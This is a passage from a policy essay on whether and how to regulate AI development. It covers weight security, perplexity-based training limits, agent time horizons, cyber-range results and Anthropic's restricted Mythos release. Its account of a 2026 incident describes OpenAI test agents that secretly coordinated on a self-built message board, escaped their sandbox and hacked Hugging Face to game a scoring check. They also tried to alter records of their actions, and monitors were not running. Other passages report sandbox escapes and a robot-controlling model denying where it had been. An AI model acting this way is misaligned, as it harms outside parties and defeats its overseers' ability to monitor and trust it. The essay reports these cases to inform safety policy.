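For systems without autonomy, METR's argument therefore supports rules on security and internal access. It gives much less support to limits on research, because a company can encrypt a program's weights, record every query and require a second person to approve risky ones while its chemists continue their research. Research on breaking cryptography is an exception, because an employee may remember a dangerous method well enough to reproduce it outside the company.

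Even security rules would be wasteful for most narrow tools. Protecting the weights achieves nothing if the developer is going to publish them, as the developers of Evo 2 did, or if an equally good program is already free to download. The rules are justified only for programs that would substantially increase a thief's ability to cause harm.

One of METR's examples is an image generator, which has no autonomy. Before releasing one, most large developers train it to refuse some requests, filter users' prompts or add watermarks. An internal version without these safeguards can produce a photorealistic picture of anything. If the public knows that such a generator exists, people can be more suspicious of pictures, but if it is secret, whoever has access can fool them more easily. Disclosure alone is therefore a defence, and it doesn't restrict research. METR accepts that disclosure can conflict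 with security, since keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft.

Howard shares the worry about insiders but concludes instead that models should be widely available. METR would let companies keep their models but have them disclose how they manage the risks, with scrutiny from outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. Howard's solution removes the motive for theft because everyone would already have the models, but it would also give a program that designs nerve agents to people who want to poison others.

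METR also recommends that companies test models before widespread internal use, secure their weights before developing more powerful models, and avoid developing any model they cannot handle safely. Only the last of these could stop a research project altogether.

### Why training is hard to reverse

A company can withdraw a model from its servers if customers misuse it, and can cut off access for employees who do. METR points out that training is less reversible, because the weights remain after training stops, and someone could steal them as long as they exist.

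This risk builds up over time. If thieves had a 2% chance of stealing a model each year, the chance over five years would be nearly 10%, even if the company never ran the model again. The company could end the risk by deleting every copy, but it would lose a model that may have been very expensive to train. METR's comparison applies only to models that a company keeps on its own servers, because it cannot take back published weights.

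A rule against releasing a dangerous model doesn't protect its weights from theft. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how a company might build such a model deliberately to study the danger, or build one by accident and discover the problem in testing. In both cases the company would probably keep the model private, but thieves could still steal it. Security rules should therefore apply by the time training begins, because the weights can be stolen from then on.

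CFG would go further by having governments decide which systems are too dangerous to develop and require safety guarantees before work on any others begins. One reason it gives is that dangerous capabilities may appear only after release, when people retrain a model or add scaffolding. It notes that removing safety training can cost as little as $200. But if testers cannot find a capability in a finished model, a regulator is even less likely to foresee it before training. Capabilities that appear after release are therefore a stronger reason to monitor released models than to require guarantees in advance.

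### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-deployment control would not have applied to it.

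The problems began during training, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, another agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the agents' message board. Their repairs unintentionally erased it, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July.

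OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the events of 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

From 11 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with login details for the company's internal messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, copied some private test data to a public page. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

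Hugging Face noticed the attack first, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

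METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Early reports had said that they were after the answers to the test. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The break-in did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the software did not make the check they were trying to pass.

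OpenAI concluded that the agents' persistence was a major cause. They rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on reasoning, some tried riskier methods. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop.

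The message board also gave the agents persistence, in the sense of memory that outlasts a task. One agent could leave notes that let another continue its work, although OpenAI had not given them a shared memory. Osogami's limit on consecutive actions would have been hard to enforce here, because nobody knew that the agents were cooperating and that their actions should be counted together.

Some agents refused to take part, and one noted in its reasoning that breaking into the servers was "clearly unethical". Their refusal prevented little, since hundreds of others carried on. When many copies of a model run at once, a safety test has to measure how badly the worst of them behave, because the average may look reassuring.

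The incident confirms that an unreleased model can harm outsiders by pursuing an unintended goal. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests a long-term plan to escape human control. The evidence applies to agents that can run code, since a program that only returns molecular structures could not have left the first note.

There have been other such cases. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI had shut down another internal system after discovering it had left its sandbox. When a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from an internal version of Anthropic's Mythos model, the company learned that the model had gained unauthorised access. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause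 investigations*.

### Weak containment or dangerous models?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, blames weak containment. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which often have an "air gap", or no physical connection to the internet. She considers the technology industry's idea of safety very different from the nuclear industry's.

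OpenAI's own findings largely support her. It used monitors to check the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misconduct, but did not run them during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI refined these monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

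OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. That may still not be enough when many agents run at once. If 5% of 1,200 agents would attack without these safeguards, there would be 60 attackers. Reducing the rate a hundredfold would still leave a 45% chance of at least one attacker, assuming the agents act independently, and that attacker could share what it found with the other agents.

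Others doubt that better containment can keep up with more capable models. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch holes but cannot patch everything that "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wants stronger containment but thinks society should prepare for even the best practices to fail. Air gaps are also less practical for AI companies than for nuclear plants. A reactor's control system does the same job every day, whereas a coding agent often needs to download software, and many customers will want to connect it to the internet after release.

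The incident therefore calls first for security rules, but their strictness should depend on what the model can do. OpenAI has adopted such a policy, which now requires monitors on all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The policy is voluntary, and Booth noted in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments.

Developers must secure an AI agent against both escape and theft. A molecule-design program needs protection only from thieves and dishonest employees. Requiring its developer to install an air gap to prevent escape, or to monitor the program's reasoning, would add expense without preventing any harm.

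### Permits and agreed limits

The strongest reason to control which models companies build is that security may fail. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on the ability to build new capabilities safely, to judge how risky they are, and to hold back when necessary ("capability restraint"). Restraint matters most when the other two abilities are weak. In July, OpenAI failed to contain its agents and took more than a week to notice.

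The value of restricting development depends on how well security works. Suppose building a model would create $100 million a year in expected harm. If security prevents 80% of that harm, a ban on building the model can prevent at most another $20 million a year, which is unlikely to justify losing a year of useful work. If security prevents only 20%, the ban could prevent another $80 million. Evidence that containment fails therefore supports limits on development, but only for the kind of system that escaped.

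Supporters of limits also argue that a rule applied only at release would miss recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance, because this would happen through internal use. AI companies increasingly worry about this possibility. Supporters add that a company that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, while a shared rule would impose the same delay on everyone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

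A government could require a permit before training begins, but an applicant would have no model to test and could only forecast its abilities. Companies can predict fairly well how accurately a model will predict text, but it is much harder to predict which skills will come with that accuracy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had foreseen which capabilities would appear at which level. A permit office could therefore set conditions on security and monitoring with some confidence, but it would often be guessing when it refused an application because of a particular danger.

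The alternative is a limit that companies agree among themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

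This is a change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The new proposal calls for conditional limits, which are less drastic than a permanent stop, but a company could still break them in secret. OpenAI had earlier called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such a body might check whether companies comply, which the November proposal leaves open.

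### Measuring capability by prediction

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives a probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next, over N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would prohibit training models whose perplexity is below a certain level. In practice, companies calculate perplexity over fragments of words rather than whole words, and they often report its logarithm, called loss.

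In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores, although this lets competitors see where the company stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures too and offers to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the effect of later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. According to the summary of Anthropic's reply in *The Case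 Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), a limit on pretraining would therefore give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better training methods.

A limit on loss could miss large gains in capability. According to published figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI's released models made up to late 2025.

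The Hugging Face incident makes the push toward reinforcement learning more worrying. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them became more common during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the incident. Limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

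*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of such a limit, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. It shows that a company might cheat by training a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every word containing that letter. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

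Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. Once it ended, or one company broke it, the companies could apply all these methods at once and quickly make up much of the delayed progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would gain time and could lead to a better standard. But they would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods, for example by limiting research on pretraining algorithms. That would be a far heavier control than a limit on finished models, because enforcing it would mean supervising what researchers investigate, while an auditor can check a finished model by measuring its perplexity.

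Anthropic is trying a lighter control. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before the company uses it for research on improving future models. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The wait gives the company time to examine a new model and restricts only the use most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement. But it is voluntary, and two weeks may be too short, since OpenAI did not understand the importance of the first note its agents left in May until July.

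### Limits on systems without autonomy

One objection to a perplexity limit is that it doesn't measure autonomy. A model fresh from pretraining only predicts text. It has broad skill but no access and almost no initiative, yet it would face the same limit as a model that a company intended to turn into an agent. The limit could also block the non-agentic predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose as a safer alternative, because it would have to predict extremely well to be useful.

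Supporters can reply that the predictor is the expensive part of an agent. A company that has one, or anyone who steals it, can turn it into an agent by adding reinforcement learning and tools. People could also misuse the predictor's skill. These replies justify protecting the weights and restricting access. They justify limiting training only if those measures are likely to fail or the developer is likely to turn the predictor into an agent.

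A limit could allow for this difference. Altman and Brockman would make the first threshold depend on whether people can monitor what models do, and monitoring is much easier when a system takes no actions. A developer might be allowed to train a better predictor than the limit normally permits if it kept the weights secure, used no reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, and let auditors check both. The exemption would end if the developer connected the model to tools that let it act. Auditors would struggle to detect a secret violation, but companies would be less tempted to use reinforcement learning if avoiding it gave them more freedom in pretraining.

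No version of the limit would do much about dangerous narrow tools. A program that designs toxic molecules may be unable to write a sentence, so its ability to predict text doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. If a government wanted to require permits for training such programs, it would have to select the programs by subject, as it does with research on dangerous pathogens.

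## How a system without autonomy becomes an agent

Lighter rules for a system that takes no actions make sense only as long as that remains true. It may soon stop being true of a general language model, because after its release other people can give it access to tools and set it up to act on its own initiative.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and returns text. Suppose a shopkeeper pastes a stock list into a chatbot every Monday and asks what to order. The chatbot suggests 40 boxes of printer paper, and the shopkeeper orders them, changes the number or ignores the advice. Four additions would let the same model place the orders itself.

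A scaffold comes first. It can be a short program that works through these steps:

1. Send the model the goal and a list of commands it may write, such as "check stock" or "search suppliers".
2. Read the text that the model returns and look for a command.
3. Run the command.
4. Add the result to the earlier text, send everything back to the model and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the model writes that the job is done, or when the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

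The model's weights have not changed, and it still only produces text, but software now carries out some of what it writes. The loop also removes the pause in which the shopkeeper used to read each answer.

The tools determine what the commands can do. A tool that looks up prices changes nothing at the shop, but one that places orders spends money, and one that sends emails does something that can't be undone.

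Memory lets the agent keep pursuing a goal across requests. The scaffold saves notes in a file and includes them in later requests, so the agent can record that a supplier's March delivery was late and plan around it in May. It can also record something incorrect and keep acting on it.

Scheduling keeps the agent running. A timer or an event such as an incoming email starts the loop without a person, so a goal the shopkeeper typed in January can lead to an order in June.

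| Addition | Speed | Reversibility | A person's chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Steps follow one another within seconds | Unchanged while commands only read information | Between runs instead of between steps, unless the scaffold pauses for approval |
| Tools | Actions take effect at once | Varies: people can delete a draft but may not recover a payment | Before the action, if the tool requires consent |
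| Memory | Later tasks start from earlier work | Errors persist until somebody corrects the notes | Requires reading the notes as well as the latest actions |
| Scheduling | Work continues at night and on holidays | Damage can build up before anyone looks | Only if somebody is watching or an alarm goes off |

Experiments that remove one part of a system at a time give some idea of what each part contributes. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a test in which general models controlled simulated robots through a common scaffold. When the researchers removed feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. When they removed the record of earlier actions, success at placing blocks in a box fell from all four layouts to two.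 In both failures, the system picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but one would expect such failures from a system that has no record of what it has just tried.

### Who can make the additions

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add all four parts. If a model stays on its developer's servers, customers can still add them by connecting their own software to it, but the developer can monitor their requests and cut off their access.

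Outside evaluators routinely turn models into agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff combine each model with a scaffold that provides tools and runs the model in a loop. They choose among several existing scaffolds, fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then run about 1,000 trials. The whole process, of which building the agent is only a small part, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

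Models differ in how well they can keep track of a long task and recover from errors, which an agent running in a loop has to do. These abilities come mostly from training, so the developer is responsible for them even if it releases only a chatbot. Agents may also improvise their own memory, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board before the Hugging Face attack.

### Tool AI and agent AI

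In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but the agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that even an AI far more capable than people could remain a tool, and that people could use it to learn how to build agents safely.

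In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are better at getting things done because they do not wait for a person, and they are better at learning because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up. Even a developer who wants only more accurate answers therefore has a reason to let the system make such choices, and each choice it is allowed to make brings it closer to being an agent.

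The delay from waiting for human approval is easy to estimate. If a job takes 100 steps of 10 seconds each, an unsupervised agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the job takes 3.6 hours. If only the five riskiest steps need approval, it takes 27 minutes. Competition therefore creates heavy pressure to drop rules that require approval for every step, but much less pressure to drop rules that require it only for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

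Branwen's prediction has held up well for general models, which companies now sell as agents and train to use tools, but less well for narrow programs. A self-driving car may rely on a route planner, but the planner itself still only returns routes. Karnofsky also anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, and he considered this a different problem from tools being unsafe. The distinction matters for policy because laws can change what people choose to build. But if a system is safe only because it has no tools, someone has to prevent people from adding them.

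### How quickly agents are improving

METR measures the progress of agents by their time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

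P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs, H is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the agent succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

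The 27 hours measure how hard a task is for a person. An agent is typically several times faster, and one working at five times an expert's speed would finish such a task in under five and a half hours. Someone who checks on it once a day would find the task already done.

The next table extrapolates from 27 hours. It also shows a slower rate of one doubling every seven months, close to the pace Cotra (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A new law may take eighteen months to come into force.

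| Extrapolation | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 10-fold: 272 hours, or 7 working weeks | 3-fold: 89 hours, or 2 working weeks |
| After 18 months | 32-fold: 864 hours, or 22 working weeks | 6-fold: 160 hours, or 4 working weeks |

A legislature that writes a rule for agents that can do a day's work may therefore find that agents can do a month's or even five months' work by the time the rule takes effect. Such forecasts can be too low or too high. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks.

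The rate of growth is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and finds that the doubling time changes by no more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Long tasks are the hardest to measure, since there are few of them and METR often has to estimate the human time. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

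Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A future tenfold increase may therefore take more or less progress than the last one did.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR notes that none involves repeated exchanges with a person. Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate,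 benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about misuse, because breaking into a computer resembles METR's tidy tasks in that the intruder can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Failure also matters less to an intruder. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 7 hours and a 10% chance on tasks of 243 hours. A criminal who can easily try 20 times may care more about the 243-hour figure than the 7-hour figure that matters to an employer.

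### Breaking into a network and moving a robot

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI agents on whole attacks against simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

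GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence. But those conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

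Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed. They show that a model may look unable to do something in one test and able to do it in another.

Robots give an agent access to physical objects. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

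The models learned to control the robot without any change to their weights, using the robot controls as one more tool and the notes as memory. A 39% failure rate would still make a household robot a poor product, and mistakes matter more in a real kitchen than in a simulation.

### Inability arguments

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause a particular harm, even if it tried or someone asked it to. Such arguments are attractive because testers can check them without knowing anything about a model's goals. For example, if the best available agent cannot break into a simple network, it matters little whether the agent would try.

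METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic relies on this kind of argument. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

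METR's agreement therefore applies to the July models and is little evidence about their successors. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew about 2.6-fold between July and December. When limited capability is the main reason to believe a model is safe, each gain in capability weakens that reason, and safeguards need to improve before it no longer holds.

For the best available models, the time remaining can be roughly estimated. If a dangerous task would take an expert K times as long as the current horizon, then

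months remaining ≈ 3.6 × log₂(K)

A task eight times as long as the horizon would come within reach in about 11 months, and one 32 times as long in 18 months. These are extrapolations based on a 50% success rate, so an occasional success could come sooner. If the horizon estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, each date would move by more than four months either way. Such expectations can also be wrong, as when the AI Security Institute expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

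The formula describes successive models. A released model does not improve on its own over time, but people can still give it a better scaffold, new tools or more computing time. An inability argument based only on the model's lack of access or initiative can therefore fail as soon as somebody connects it to a tool.

### Programs that agents can use

No scaffold can turn a molecule-design program into an agent. The loop described earlier works because a language model can read an open-ended goal, write a suitable command and interpret the result. A design program only takes in the properties a chemist wants and returns structures. A script could run it repeatedly, keeping the best structures and requesting better ones, but the program still could not order an ingredient or notice that a delivery was late.

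An agent can use a program that lacks autonomy. Lee and colleagues found that agents could already take the first steps with biological design tools. The combined system has the agent's initiative and the program's specialised skill. The RoboColiseum robot test suggests why people might combine the two. General models were better at following instructions and judging space, while a specialised program was better at opening doors and pouring.

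A design program that cannot act by itself should remain that way for as long as it exists. But even if only trained chemists can operate it now, the next general model may also be able to, without any change to the program. A regulator who relied on the program being difficult to operate would need to reassess it as agents improve, and any limits on who may use it should also cover use by other software.

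### Testing for tools that come later

A pre-deployment test of a general model has to cover the agents that people could build from it. Developers and evaluators should therefore test it with the best scaffold and tools they can find, even if the product is only a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, show how much the scaffold can affect a score. The model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%, and MindStudio attributes a large part of that to the scaffold.

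Testers also need to allow many tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance on the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges was still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A model that fails at such a limit might still be capable of the attack with more tokens.

A model that behaves well in written scenarios may not do so when it controls a robot, so asking it what it would do is a poor substitute for letting it act in a simulation. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought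 a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so failure rates in a real home should not be expected to match these.

The controls a model is given may matter as well. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how language models controlled several robots, from direct motor commands to more general instructions. A test that offers only one of these methods could miss what a model can do with another.

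Two of the additions, memory and scheduling, require longer tests. Testers should run many copies at once, let agents keep notes across tasks, and check whether an operator can stop them partway and undo what they have done. A test of short, separate conversations could not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents used.

The test report should state which tools, budget and safeguards the testers used, and how far the model was from completing each dangerous task. A major new tool or scaffold should trigger another test, much as a change of tools could invalidate the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose. Retesting works for models on a developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict a model that fails. With an open-weight model, a later test can only provide a warning. Its developer therefore needs a wider safety margin at release, and has to assume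 that users will remove the safeguards.

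## Whether later defences can replace early restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences than hold back models. If patching, screening and lawsuits can prevent most of the harm, an early restriction may not be justified. Cybersecurity is the best test of this, because in 2026 a company held back a model over its hacking skill and gave defenders a head start.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

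On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

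Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Glasswing both restricted early access and invested in resilience, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

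The strictest phase lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed. The public therefore got a model of similar general ability but could not freely use its hacking skill. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks.

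Two reports bear on whether Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify early restrictions. The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to crash or take over a program with it. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good and had launched without causing a catastrophe, but some of the scores they relied on came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

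The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

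Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, whereas attackers also have to exploit them. A control that withholds only a model's ability to exploit flaws therefore hinders defenders less than one that withholds the whole model. It still hinders them somewhat, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the November count on Anthropic's dashboard with the figures for May. The May figures come from a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list and from Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

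| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of reported flaws tripled in just over five months. Maintainers released about 23 patches a week in that time, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an outside check and some describe harmless bugs. Curl's maintainers published 34 such reports, of which they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor.

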